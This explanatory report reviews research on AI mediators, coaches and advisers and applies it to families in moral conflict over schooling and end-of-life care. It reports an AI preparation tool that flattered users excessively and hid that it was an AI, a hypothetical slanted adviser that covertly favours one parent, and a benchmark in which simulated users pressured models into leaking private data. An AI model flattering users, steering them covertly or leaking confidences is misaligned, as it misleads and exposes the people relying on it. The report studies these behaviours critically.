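An AI mediator joins the conversation between the parties, whereas people who use the Habermas Machine write and rate texts alone. An AI coach helps one party prepare for the conversation or get through it. No published study appears to have tested whether either can help a family with a real conflict of values. Researchers have tried them on an invented refund dispute, an invented quarrel between roommates, and couples' own arguments by text message. Ruth and Daniel have little better evidence than this to rely on.

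### Mediating a refund dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared AI mediators with human ones. They had 164 people in the United States play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt. In the scenario, the buyer wanted the shirt for a sick nephew and thought the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o played every buyer, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

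Each seller first divided 100 points among four issues (the refund, the two reviews and the apologies) to show how much each mattered, and could earn a bonus for getting what mattered most. In the argument that followed, sellers had an AI mediator, a novice mediator recruited online, or no mediator. Both kinds of mediator had the same short instructions and could see how each side had divided its points. In the AI version, GPT-5 mini decided after every message whether to step in, and GPT-5 wrote the mediator's messages. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away.

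| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Opportunities used to suggest a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |

The mediators differed most clearly in how often they suggested trades. The AI suggested one at 38% of its opportunities to speak, and its suggestions were specific. For example, it proposed that the buyer post a brief apology while the seller removed a review and gave 20% store credit. Human mediators were more likely to tell the pair that both would have to compromise.

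The AI also calmed sellers. GPT-4.1 scored their messages for anger, fear and sadness, and the combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before an AI intervention to 0.18 just after. It didn't fall significantly after human interventions, or in unmediated disputes at the points where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in. These scores are rough, because GPT-4.1 agreed moderately with human raters about anger but hardly at all about fear or sadness.

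The mediators did not significantly change how many disputes ended in agreement. With about 50 disputes in each group, chance could easily produce the gap between 47% and 58%. The experiment also doesn't show how the AI would compare with a trained mediator.

### What a refund dispute leaves out

Hale and Gratch also measured how much room each dispute left for trades. They wrote the buyer's points as a list of four numbers, *b*, and the seller's as another, *s*, then calculated the *integrative potential*:

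IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

The potential is 0 if the two people divide their points in the same way and 1 if they care about entirely different things. The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund. A seller with average priorities also cared most about the refund, so the potential was only about 0.08. With a seller who cared only about removing the buyer's review, it would be about 0.77, because the buyer could take down the review in return for the refund. Pairs with more potential seemed to gain more from having the AI rather than a human mediator, but the result for their combined score narrowly missed statistical significance.

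On the choice of school, Ruth and Daniel would each put all 100 points on the same issue, so their potential is 0. A mediator that suggests a trade after more than a third of the messages could do harm, because people with a protected value tend to find such offers insulting.

The refund dispute had a moral side, because each party accused the other of dishonesty. In one exchange under a human mediator, the pair had nearly agreed on a full refund for the returned shirt. The talks then collapsed over blame rather than money, when the buyer refused to apologise unless the seller admitted a mistake. This is only one exchange, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

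Calmer messages would probably help both families, though anger can also be informative. Hale and Gratch quote the mediation scholars Picard and Siltanen, who see emotion as the way to discover which values a conflict threatens. If an AI soothes Ana before anyone has asked why she is angry, she and Mark may stay polite without discussing her belief that he is proposing to kill their mother. Ana also has less reason to settle than the sellers, who lost their bonus if the talks failed, because she keeps the outcome she wants if she and Mark don't agree.

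Some tests use subjects closer to Ruth and Daniel's, but with simulated people. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had twelve language models write calming messages for hostile Reddit threads on six subjects. Another model graded the messages, and all twelve models scored lowest on religion, though only by a fraction of a point out of ten. When a model simulated the users' replies, mediation softened the tone but had little effect on how much the users argued.

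*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated whole negotiations over business and public policy. With the most stubborn parties, a mediator designed to be socially intelligent raised an AI-scored measure of agreement by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for a generic mediator. But the score included openness to compromise, so someone who understood the other side perfectly but refused to compromise would lower it.

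### Preparing one person at a time

Many mediators talk to each party before the joint session, but they often skip this in family cases. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 61% skipped substantive discussions before the first session in family cases, compared with 34% in civil cases. Bergen and Kraus built an AI system to hold these discussions. One part predicts what the person cares about, another talks with them, a third checks each message before the person sees it, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator.

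In the study, 38 students prepared for an invented dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5 with the AI and from 3.1 to 3.7 with a human. So did confidence that the outcome would be good for everyone. The AI also predicted the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95. But neither the AI nor the human mediators made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates, and help understanding each other is probably what Ruth and Daniel need most.

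The AI was also too agreeable. About 37% of its messages included affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators'. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important afterward than before (by 0.20 points), while those who talked to a person rated them less important (by 0.36). The checking stage had rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each compliment seemed harmless on its own and the check didn't assess their combined effect.

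Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask questions such as "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" They also made the checker stricter. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17%. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The groups were small and the researchers didn't randomly assign students to the two versions, so the new instructions may not explain every difference. They reported no change in how important the second group thought the issues were, so the experiment doesn't show whether less praise made anyone more flexible.

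More flexibility isn't always an improvement in a value conflict. A student who decides quiet hours matter less may be easier to live with. But if Ruth rated her duty to God as less important after a ten-minute chat, Daniel might be pleased, and she could still fairly question how the chatbot had influenced her. An AI that prepares her should help her explain the duty and understand Daniel's objection, without treating a lower rating as success.

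Nobody in either study went on to negotiate, and Bergen and Kraus leave family disputes to future work. Their instructions told the AI to introduce itself as a mediator and not to mention being an AI unless the student asked. Ruth should know from the start that she is talking to a machine, especially because it will write a report about her.

### Coaching couples during an argument

*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to family life because it involved real couples. Its messaging app holds back a hostile message before the partner sees it. The app uses Nonviolent Communication, psychologist Marshall Rosenberg's method of describing events without judging, naming one's feelings and needs, and making a request. The sender can revise the message or send it unchanged, and the partner never sees the app's advice. A separate button offers an analysis of what both partners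 feel and need.

Eighteen couples completed the simulated phase, and 31 people, with an average age of 24, provided usable data. Each couple held four 16-minute text discussions about their own disagreements, one without help and one with each of three versions of the app. The basic version gave only a warning. The neutral version also suggested wording and analysed feelings and needs, and the empathetic version did the same in a warm tone and praised people for revising. Afterwards, participants rated the discussion on seven-point scales.

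The warning alone made no significant difference. With either of the other versions, people reported less aggression and better communication (a median of 5.7 against 5.0 without help). Only the empathetic version significantly improved ratings of self-reflection and of seeing the partner's side (6.0 against 5.2). Seven couples then used the app during real conflicts for four weeks, a phase too small for statistical tests. Some preferred the neutral version because they had no patience for long, warm messages when they were angry.

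These are participants' opinions of their own behaviour, and one person admitted to using aggressive language to test the app. The researchers excluded the most heated topics and any that participants thought too sensitive. The suggested topics included parenting and religious views, so a couple like Ruth and Daniel might have taken part. But the researchers published no results by topic, so readers can't tell whether the app helped such couples.

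The app's method could also weaken Ruth's case. Under its instructions, commands and accusations aimed at the partner count as destructive, including "You must listen to me." If Ruth writes "You must let me raise her in the faith," the app might hold the message back and suggest "I feel anxious because I need you to respect my beliefs." That is gentler, but it replaces her claim with a statement about her feelings, as human mediators sometimes do. An app that removed the insults and kept the claim would serve both of them better.

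Other tools let people practise alone. In Chun, Zhang and Xia's *ConflictLens* (2025), users upload a real conflict and rehearse with an AI playing their partner. Only three experts have evaluated the tool. The simulated partner has a conflict style, such as avoidant or hostile, rather than moral beliefs, so Ruth could practise staying calm with it but might get no idea how Daniel would answer.

### When a mediator starts giving advice

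A mediator may seem neutral mainly because it does little. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 12 students in Taiwan a scripted disagreement. In teams of three, the students played a technologist, a businessperson and a designer, and had 15 minutes to divide ten points among a project's tasks. When an AI called Spritz detected tension, it paused the discussion, questioned each student privately and gave the group an anonymous summary.

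In a workshop afterwards, students described Spritz as a "secretary", a "listener" and a "mediator". They thought it was neutral, and one felt that its gentle manner made people more willing to concede. When they imagined a better version, several wanted it to assess options, explain one field's terms to another or challenge the team with new perspectives. Explaining terms seemed compatible with neutrality, but advice and challenges made them question whether the AI was biased and what authority it had. One student objected that an AI can't take responsibility for what it says. Another expected team members who disliked its judgement to dismiss it for not understanding the situation.

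This evidence comes from 12 people who argued over made-up priorities and then reflected on roles that Spritz never played. Their worry still applies to the family cases. Ana and Mark can each correct an AI's summary of their positions, but if the AI then advises removing the tube, Ana has reason to wonder whether the summary was already slanted towards that advice. Making concessions easier isn't entirely neutral either, because it most affects whoever is readier to concede. The researchers recommend that the AI show when it is summarising, translating, advising or challenging, and let people revise or withhold private comments before it shares them.

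### Facing the opposing view alone

A tool called CONSIDER instead has one person talk to an AI that takes the opposite moral view. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, its designers, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), say they don't want it to bring people to the middle, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds authoritative. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that an opposing view is worth facing because it may be true, may contain part of the truth, or may at least help people understand why they believe what they do.

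A session has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic from a list, such as abortion, immigration or war, and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. An AI asks what the user believes, why and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct.
3. A separate AI uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values, commitments it won't give up and a main reason for rejecting the user's position.
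4. Another AI argues from that profile. It asks questions as well as making objections, and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. The user gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed and disagreed, which moral concerns came up and how much "epistemic humility" the user showed.

Writing the profile before the argument starts guards against sycophancy. An AI that improvised its position might drift towards Ruth's or just reverse whatever she had written.

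The only testing so far was in February 2026, when sixteen experts tried CONSIDER and discussed its risks. No study has measured whether it clarifies anyone's values or improves a later conversation with a real person. The risks the experts identified include people coming to prefer arguing with the AI, treating the exchange as a contest or becoming more entrenched. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool assumes liberal ideals of individual autonomy and open debate. The humility score may be an example, because it rewards users for admitting uncertainty. Ruth might lose marks for being sure of God's command, while the standard would suit Daniel, who wants their daughter to keep an open mind.

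Practising on an invented opponent could still help Ruth, as long as she doesn't mistake that opponent for her husband, Daniel. CONSIDER might give her a secular father who thinks religion is harmful, while Daniel loves the hymns. She could ask Daniel to read the profile and cross out what he doesn't believe. That would start a conversation between them, which is what CONSIDER's designers want the exercise to lead to.

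### Moral reframing

Another approach is to translate between the two moral vocabularies. *Moral reframing* means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values instead of the speaker's own. Feinberg and Willer tested it on political disputes in the United States in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015). In one experiment, conservatives found a case for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans" than when it appealed to fairness and equality.

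Stanford University (2015) similarly reports that arguments to conservatives for national health insurance, and to liberals for high military spending and for making English the official language, worked better when they fitted the audience's values. People rarely argue this way unprompted. When asked for a moral argument, they tend to give the one they believe themselves, so Ruth would probably quote scripture to Daniel, and Daniel would probably talk to her about freedom.

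Feinberg and Willer (2019) reviewed the research on moral framing and found that it was generally effective at persuading people. Later work suggests people can learn the skill. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students who had taken an online course on talking across differences were more accurate at matching moral messages to an audience than students still waiting to take it. In a second study, students improved over a semester. Neither result shows that the people they argued with felt better understood.

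Language models can also reframe a moral view to fit the listener's values. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) gives the instructions for an experiment in which one model tries to change another's opinion on a moral problem. One option is for the persuading model to infer the other's core values from the conversation and present its own view as consistent with them. No published study appears to have tested an AI reframing one family member's moral view for another.

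### Explaining Ruth's view or arguing for it

An AI could explain Ruth's view in terms that mean something to Daniel by writing, "You wouldn't break a promise to a friend just because somebody else found it inconvenient. Ruth sees raising your daughter in the faith as something she owes to God, so she doesn't think she is free to trade it away." The comparison uses an idea Daniel already accepts to show him what kind of claim Ruth is making. He can understand it fully and still reply that nobody owes God anything, or that such an obligation can't bind their daughter.

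The AI could instead write: "A child who grows up inside a tradition has something definite to accept or reject, so the congregation's school may leave her freer to choose." This is moral reframing as Feinberg and Willer tested it. It gives Daniel a different reason from Ruth's to accept her conclusion. If the school turned out to make children less free, Daniel would lose his reason to agree, while Ruth would still believe she had a duty. An AI that offers him this argument unasked is advocating for Ruth's choice of school.

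Spouses may persuade each other, so Ruth may use the argument herself if she believes it, and an AI may help her write it if Daniel knows it is helping her. An AI that has promised to help both parents creates a problem if it presents an argument for one parent's view as an explanation of that view. To tell an explanation from an argument, it helps to ask whether Ruth would recognise the reason as her own and whether Daniel could accept the whole message without changing his mind about the school.

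Defenders of reframing could reply that understanding and persuasion often come together. A parent who finally sees that the other is acting from duty may well soften, and an adviser can't be expected to prevent that. Feinberg, quoted in Aspen Ideas' *How to Talk Politics in a Divided America*, adds that people can't reframe an argument until they understand the other side's values. But while Ruth learns something about Daniel if she has to find an argument he would respect, she may learn nothing if an AI writes it for her. Asking each parent to try reframing their own argument for the other, and then to check the result with them, therefore seems more useful than having the AI do it.

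The AI could also put equal effort into reframing each person's view for the other, for example by arguing to Ruth that God wants willing worship and so Daniel's school is better. But the two arguments may not be equally good. If models are more fluent about autonomy and care than about religious duty, they may be better at persuading Daniel on Ruth's behalf than at persuading Ruth on Daniel's. Ruth faces a different danger if the whole discussion ends up in Daniel's vocabulary, where her duty becomes one consideration among many. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) examined the moral language in discussions with AI teammates. Words about care made up 7% to 8% of the language whether the AI was supportive or contrarian, while words about sanctity made up less than 1%. An AI that translates into the most common terms would rarely ask Daniel to learn any of Ruth's.

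Willer told Stanford PACS (2020) that moral reframing involves appealing to "moral values that you assume that they may have". An adviser working with two people can ask them what their values are instead of assuming, as a campaign addressing millions of strangers may reasonably do.

Reframing can also tempt an adviser to bend the facts. Mark cares most about suffering, so an AI explaining Ana's position to him could easily say that their mother would suffer without the tube. Ana's objection doesn't depend on that claim, and it may not be true with good palliative care. Their mother's doctors should say whether she would suffer before an AI uses the claim as an argument.

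## How an AI adviser should proceed, and when it should stop being neutral

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for advising two people whose moral frameworks clash, and professional bodies haven't written one for AI. The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) gives mediators general principles because there are too many AI tools, changing too fast, for the Council to assess each one. The procedure below therefore combines steps supported by some evidence, mostly from studies of strangers, with steps supported only by argument.

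### An order of work

1. *Establish whose account is missing.* If Ruth is typing alone, the adviser tells her it has heard only her side and asks what Daniel would correct. If both are present, it collects each account before either parent reads the other's. Evidence supports the need for this step, since chatbots often accept whichever story they hear. Whether asking Ruth to supply Daniel's corrections makes the advice fairer is untested.
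2. *Separate facts from values.* The adviser lists the claims that somebody could check and asks each parent what they would choose if the other were right about them. There is some evidence for this. Parents in Omagh learned a great deal in one day, and citizens in Queensland largely agreed about a road after four days of discussion.
3. *State each view so that its holder accepts the statement.* The adviser drafts, asks for corrections and redrafts. Evidence supports the redrafting, because people in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred statements revised in response to their criticisms. Those were statements for a group, though, not summaries of one person's view.
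4. *Ask the parties how they want to decide,* before anyone rates the options. AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) include structuring the process among the decisions that belong to the parties. The evidence is weak. Citizens' forums whose members wrote their own rules improved most, but nobody assigned them to do so at random.
5. *Offer options, with what each would cost either framework.* This rests on argument only. The adviser should put equal work into making each option feasible, and shouldn't put a price on a protected value.
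6. *Record what stays unresolved and when to revisit it.* This also rests mainly on argument. AFCC advises mediators to offer people time to reflect before they sign, and to allow time for consulting lawyers, therapists or religious figures.

The order of the steps is also a matter of argument. The adviser states each person's views before proposing a procedure, because Ruth has little reason to trust a procedure from an adviser that has just misdescribed her faith. A couple whose disagreement turns out to be about facts can stop after the second step.

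Even this procedure isn't perfectly neutral. Ruth may object that a duty has no "cost" to compare with other costs. The adviser can instead ask what each option would require her to do or give up, which Daniel can answer too.

### The school dispute, handled in two ways

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are talking to an AI adviser together. Ruth writes that she owes it to God to raise their daughter in the faith and won't negotiate over it. Daniel writes that the girl should choose her own beliefs. A fair adviser and a slanted one might both reply politely.

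The fair adviser writes, "Ruth, you believe God requires this of you, and that Daniel's disagreement doesn't release you. Daniel, you believe parents have no authority to settle your daughter's beliefs. What have I got wrong?" Daniel narrows the dispute by answering that he doesn't mind the girl learning the faith, but does mind her spending every day among people who all share it.

The slanted adviser writes, "Ruth has a deep religious commitment, and Daniel would like to keep things open." This is friendly to both, but it describes Ruth's position as a commitment and Daniel's as only a preference.

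When they turn to the facts, the fair adviser suggests that the parents ask both head teachers the same questions, including how often pupils meet children of other beliefs and how teachers talk about religion. The slanted adviser asks Daniel, "Would it help to know how much science the congregation's school teaches?" The information may be accurate, but it answers an objection to only one school.

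Next, the fair adviser asks Ruth whether her duty requires this particular school or only that the girl learn the faith. It asks Daniel whether the girl's freedom requires the public school or only that she know people who believe other things. It also asks how they want to decide if they still disagree. The slanted adviser writes, "Ruth has told us what she can't give up. Daniel, what would make the congregation's school work for you?" With this considerate-sounding question, the adviser treats Ruth's conviction as a fixed limit and Daniel's as a problem to manage, without having asked him what he can't give up.

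The fair adviser ends with the options: "If she goes to the congregation's day school until she is eleven, Daniel would have to accept five years in which nearly everyone she meets at school shares one faith. If she goes to the public school across town, Ruth would have to do most of the religious teaching herself and accept school days outside the faith. You still disagree about whether the duty covers schooling. Shall we write that down and choose a date to look at it again?" The slanted adviser suggests trying the congregation's school for a year to see how she settles. By then she will have friends there, so the trial will have created a new reason to stay.

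Daniel would struggle to object to any single sentence from the slanted adviser. The slant is visible only across the whole conversation, or when somebody swaps the parents' positions and finds that the adviser now asks Ruth what would make the public school work.

### Fear and violence

If Ruth is afraid of Daniel, she can't negotiate freely, and an adviser that stays neutral between them helps him get his way. AFCC uses the term coercive control for behaviour that makes one person submit to another through force, threats, prying or isolation. An adviser therefore has to ask about fear before it starts the six steps.

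An adviser that waits for people to mention violence will often miss it. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe et al., 2011) cites a study of wives in marital therapy, only 6% of whom mentioned violence when describing their main marital problems. When interviewers asked each spouse separately, 44% of wives reported it, and 53% did so on a questionnaire that listed specific acts.

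Ballard and colleagues then studied 61 cases at two mediation clinics in Indiana. The mediators had training in domestic violence, read court records, and asked about past conflict and whether the parents felt comfortable sitting together. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the parents also completed a questionnaire about specific acts, and the mediators didn't see the questionnaire. The mediators missed about half of the cases in which a parent reported violence on it.

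*Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation* (Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger trial at a court in Washington, DC. Staff interviewed 741 people separately. In some cases they asked a general question, "Has there been violence in your relationship?" In others they asked about specific acts, such as whether the partner had slapped, choked or pinned the person down. Of those asked the general question, 39% reported violence, compared with 55% of those asked about specific acts. Among men, the figures were 25% and 51%.

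The specific questions also identified twice as many high-risk cases (53% against 26%), meaning cases with at least three of four warning signs: violence, injury, fear and weapons. Some of the gap arose because the specific questions covered milder injuries and more kinds of fear. The type of screen made no significant difference to how many cases staff kept out of joint mediation, but nearly twice as many of the cases kept out were high-risk with the specific questions. The trial didn't follow families to see whether anyone was safer as a result.

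An AI adviser should likewise ask each person alone, about specific acts, because an honest answer in a shared thread could put Ruth in danger. Even a private chat is unsafe if Daniel can open her phone. If the adviser can't be sure of privacy, it can instead show both of them the same general information about abuse, where to get help, and when joint advice is unsuitable.

People disagree about whether to use mediation when someone reports violence. Many advocates for victims think it can't be fair between an abuser and the person abused. Defenders reply that automatic exclusion assumes that no victim can protect her own interests, and sends families into litigation that may be worse for them. A randomised trial supports part of that reply. *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution* compared litigation with two kinds of mediation in 196 cases involving high levels of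 violence. The mediator either moved between parents in separate rooms or met them by video. Parents felt safer and more satisfied in mediation than in court, and the cases sent to court took three times as long to resolve.

Those parents had a court's mediation service and a process designed to keep them safe, and a chatbot provides neither. If Ruth says she is afraid, the chatbot should stop the joint work and tell her privately how to reach a domestic abuse service. It can tell both parents that this decision needs a human professional, which is true and doesn't reveal what she said.

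### The child's interests

The girl is not a party to her parents' agreement and can't walk away from it, which is a strong reason for an adviser to speak up for her. But Ruth and Daniel disagree about her interests, so an adviser that defends "the child's interests" in general may be defending Daniel's position.

It can avoid this by dropping its neutrality first over harms that both frameworks recognise, such as beatings, untreated illness, bullying or never learning to read. Daniel might object that this protects her too little, because two parents could agree to keep a daughter out of education altogether. The adviser therefore also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the parents' consent, and the law on child protection and schooling is the most obvious candidate. Ruth could fairly answer that majorities write those laws, so the adviser should admit that it is applying an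 outside norm rather than call the result neutral.

It also shouldn't treat a parent's religion as a warning sign. *Mediating religious disputes about children's medical treatment* (Lindsey, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who had experience of such disputes in England and Wales. One mother, whose baby was on life support, recalled that staff writing to an ethics body answered a question about mental health with "The mother believes in God." After mediation, she agreed to withdraw the treatment. Lindsey found no evidence that mediating religious disputes led to agreements that undermined a child's best interests. Other families agreed to try a medication or a plan of care and discuss it again at the next meeting, much as in the sixth step.

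This is modest evidence. Only one of the 17 was a parent, and the disputes were between families and medical staff rather than between two parents. Most of the religious families either accepted the doctors' recommendation or went to court, so the interviews provide little information about whether mediation ever led a hospital to change its position.

### Unlawful options and false claims

Suppose Ruth asks the adviser to help her move abroad with the girl without telling Daniel. It should refuse, since the plan takes away his share of the decision and in many countries would be child abduction. The case is less clear if both parents like a small religious school that the authorities haven't licensed. Laws can be unjust, and religious minorities have sometimes had to break them to teach their children at all. The adviser can discuss that history and explain how to challenge the licensing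 rule, but it shouldn't help the parents break it, because the girl could lose her school place halfway through the year. It should tell them that it is ruling the school out on legal, not moral, grounds and that a lawyer should check the legal position.

The adviser should correct false factual claims whichever parent benefits. If Ruth makes four false claims and Daniel makes one, she may feel that the adviser is siding with him, but it should still check both parents' claims by the same standard, even if it corrects her more often. It can reduce that impression by checking all the claims before reporting on any of them, and by giving its source for each answer, since it can be wrong too.

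Some claims mix fact and faith. A consultant told Lindsey's team about a mother who was convinced her child responded to her in ways nobody else could see, and that God would make the child better. An adviser could treat the responses as something for doctors to test, ideally with the mother present, but it can't test what God will do. If Ana reports that her mother squeezes her hand, it would be rude and careless for the adviser to treat this as a religious claim.

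### What their mother would have wanted

In the hospital case, unlike the school case, the adviser can suggest *substituted judgement*, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if she could. This replaces Ana's and Mark's values with their mother's. She left no instructions, but there may be evidence of what she would have wanted, such as what she said after a neighbour's stroke, how she handled her husband's last illness and what her faith meant to her.

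Dubler and Liebman describe a similar case in *Bioethics Mediation*. Clarence Corning, aged 86, had suffered a stroke, was fed through a tube and kept getting infections. His son and daughter, who shared the power to decide for him, delayed treatments and argued with staff for weeks. A doctor later admitted that nobody had told them their father was dying.

Dubler and Liebman would first have had the medical team agree on the prognosis. They would then have sat down with the family and, before asking for any decision, said, "Tell me about Dad." After that they would have expressed admiration for the family's love, discussed the diagnosis and the options, and asked what he would have wanted.

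In another of their cases, Edward Davidoff's wife demanded every possible treatment after his heart surgery failed. A mediator told her plainly that her husband might die that day and that he had told staff he did "not want to be kept alive on machines". She asked for a rabbi and soon agreed to stop. Ana's case is different because her mother did not make her wishes clear and because Mark is arguing with Ana, whereas nobody was arguing with Davidoff's wife.

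Bioethics mediators aim for a "principled resolution", a plan that everyone accepts and that also fits established ethical principles and the law. *A "Principled Resolution"* (Dubler, 2011) applies the idea to disputes within families as well as disputes with doctors. Under this standard, the mediator is not neutral about every outcome. If the siblings agreed on something their mother had clearly refused, the mediator should not accept it.

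An AI adviser could ask Ana and Mark to write down separately what their mother said or did that bears on the decision about the tube, when it happened and who else heard it. Each will tend to remember things that support their own view, so the adviser should also ask each for a memory that counts against it. The result could go against either sibling. If their mother often said that only God may end a life, Mark would have a strong reason to leave the tube in, even though he thinks that is cruel.

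Ana may reject substituted judgement, because if nobody may end a life by withholding food, her mother's wishes don't make it permissible. The method puts the patient's own choice first, which is itself a moral position, and the adviser should acknowledge that. Ana might still accept that she shouldn't decide for her mother by her own conscience, and let the doctors act on the evidence of her mother's wishes without endorsing what they do.

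The evidence of what the patient wanted may also be too thin. In England and Wales, according to *Conflict before the courtroom*, a patient's clearly known wishes prevail. Otherwise the decision depends on her best interests, and neither the family nor the medical team can simply impose its view, so the original dispute returns. Fiester (2024) argues in *Surrogate Wars* that health professionals share a ranking of "best interest values" that often can't be reconciled with the values of the people deciding for a patient. Turning to best interests could therefore add a third moral framework to the two already in conflict.

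### Secrets told in private

Suppose Ana privately tells the adviser that her mother once watched a neighbour being tube-fed and said, "Never let them do that to me." Ana hasn't told Mark. If the adviser keeps the secret and continues advising them both, it helps her mislead him and perhaps override their mother's wishes.

The adviser should therefore set the terms before any private conversation. It can promise not to repeat the feelings and doubts each sibling shares, such as Mark's exhaustion. It should also warn both siblings that it can't keep helping them jointly if one of them withholds evidence of their mother's wishes. If Ana still refuses to share such evidence with Mark or the doctors, the adviser should withdraw without giving the reason. This warning may make people say less, so the exception should be narrow.

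Current models don't keep secrets reliably. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on workplace tasks with several users. In one task, a model had to protect restricted information, such as salaries, from simulated colleagues who faked permission, applied pressure or played roles. Over ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for giving people the information they were entitled to. In a family, a model like Claude Sonnet 5 might eventually let slip that Mark isn't sleeping, while one like GPT-5.6 Sol might refuse to tell Ana something Mark had asked it to pass on.

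GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse when users' requests conflicted, correctly carrying out 86.8% of tasks, compared with 94.2% when the requests were compatible. Yang and colleagues attribute such problems to developers training models and building chat systems for a single user. They suggest that without a rule for settling conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively.

These results have limited relevance to families. In the test of conflicting instructions, everyone had a rank, and the right answer was usually to obey the most senior person. Ruth and Daniel have equal standing, so a good adviser would point out the conflict and let them resolve it, which the test didn't measure.

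Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, propose that separate software, rather than the model, decide who may see what. The software gives each user's conversation to a separate copy of the model and blocks any reply that contains protected text. It prevented leaks under every attack they tried, with four different models. Separate copies would suit a family well, because a model writing to Ana can't reveal what it never received. Blocking replies would help less, because software can search for a salary figure but could miss a hint at Mark's secret, such as "someone in the family may need a rest". A joint summary has to draw on both conversations, so it should include only wording that each sibling has approved.

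### Whether the adviser should give its own view

Ruth and Daniel may eventually ask the adviser which school it would choose. One policy is never to answer, because the same model advises many families, people tend to mistake its opinions for impartial judgement, and Du's audit suggests that it might answer differently if asked again. An AI also can't take responsibility for its advice, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that its judgements shouldn't carry the same authority as those of people who can. Fiester argues elsewhere, about human advisers in hospitals, that mediation is the only ethically justifiable way to resolve conflicts of values in a pluralistic society.

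The case against permanent silence is that an unstated view can still influence the advice, as it did with the slanted adviser. If the adviser states its view, Ruth and Daniel can argue with it. They are also adults asking together, and they would be free to ask a rabbi or a psychologist the same question.

When both parents ask the adviser for its own view, it should give one, but only after they have worked through the options, and in a form that either parent can reject. It might write, "I lean towards the public school across town, because I give most weight to her knowing people with different beliefs. If you think a duty to God comes first, you should reject that reason and my conclusion." The developer should first run the question several times with the parents' positions swapped. If the answer keeps changing, the adviser should say that it has no stable view.

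If only one parent asks for the adviser's opinion during a joint session, the adviser should give it only if the other parent agrees, and should then answer them both. Otherwise Ruth could tell Daniel that the AI is on her side. If she has come alone for personal advice, refusing to give any opinion would be unhelpful. The adviser can tell her that enrolling the girl without Daniel's knowledge would be wrong, but it shouldn't judge the choice of school after hearing from only one parent.

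Ana and Mark should get a different answer even if they ask together. The adviser's opinion about the sanctity of life has no more bearing on their mother's wishes than their own do, and nobody can undo her death if the adviser is wrong. The adviser can tell them how strong the evidence of her wishes looks and which of her friends or doctors they haven't asked.
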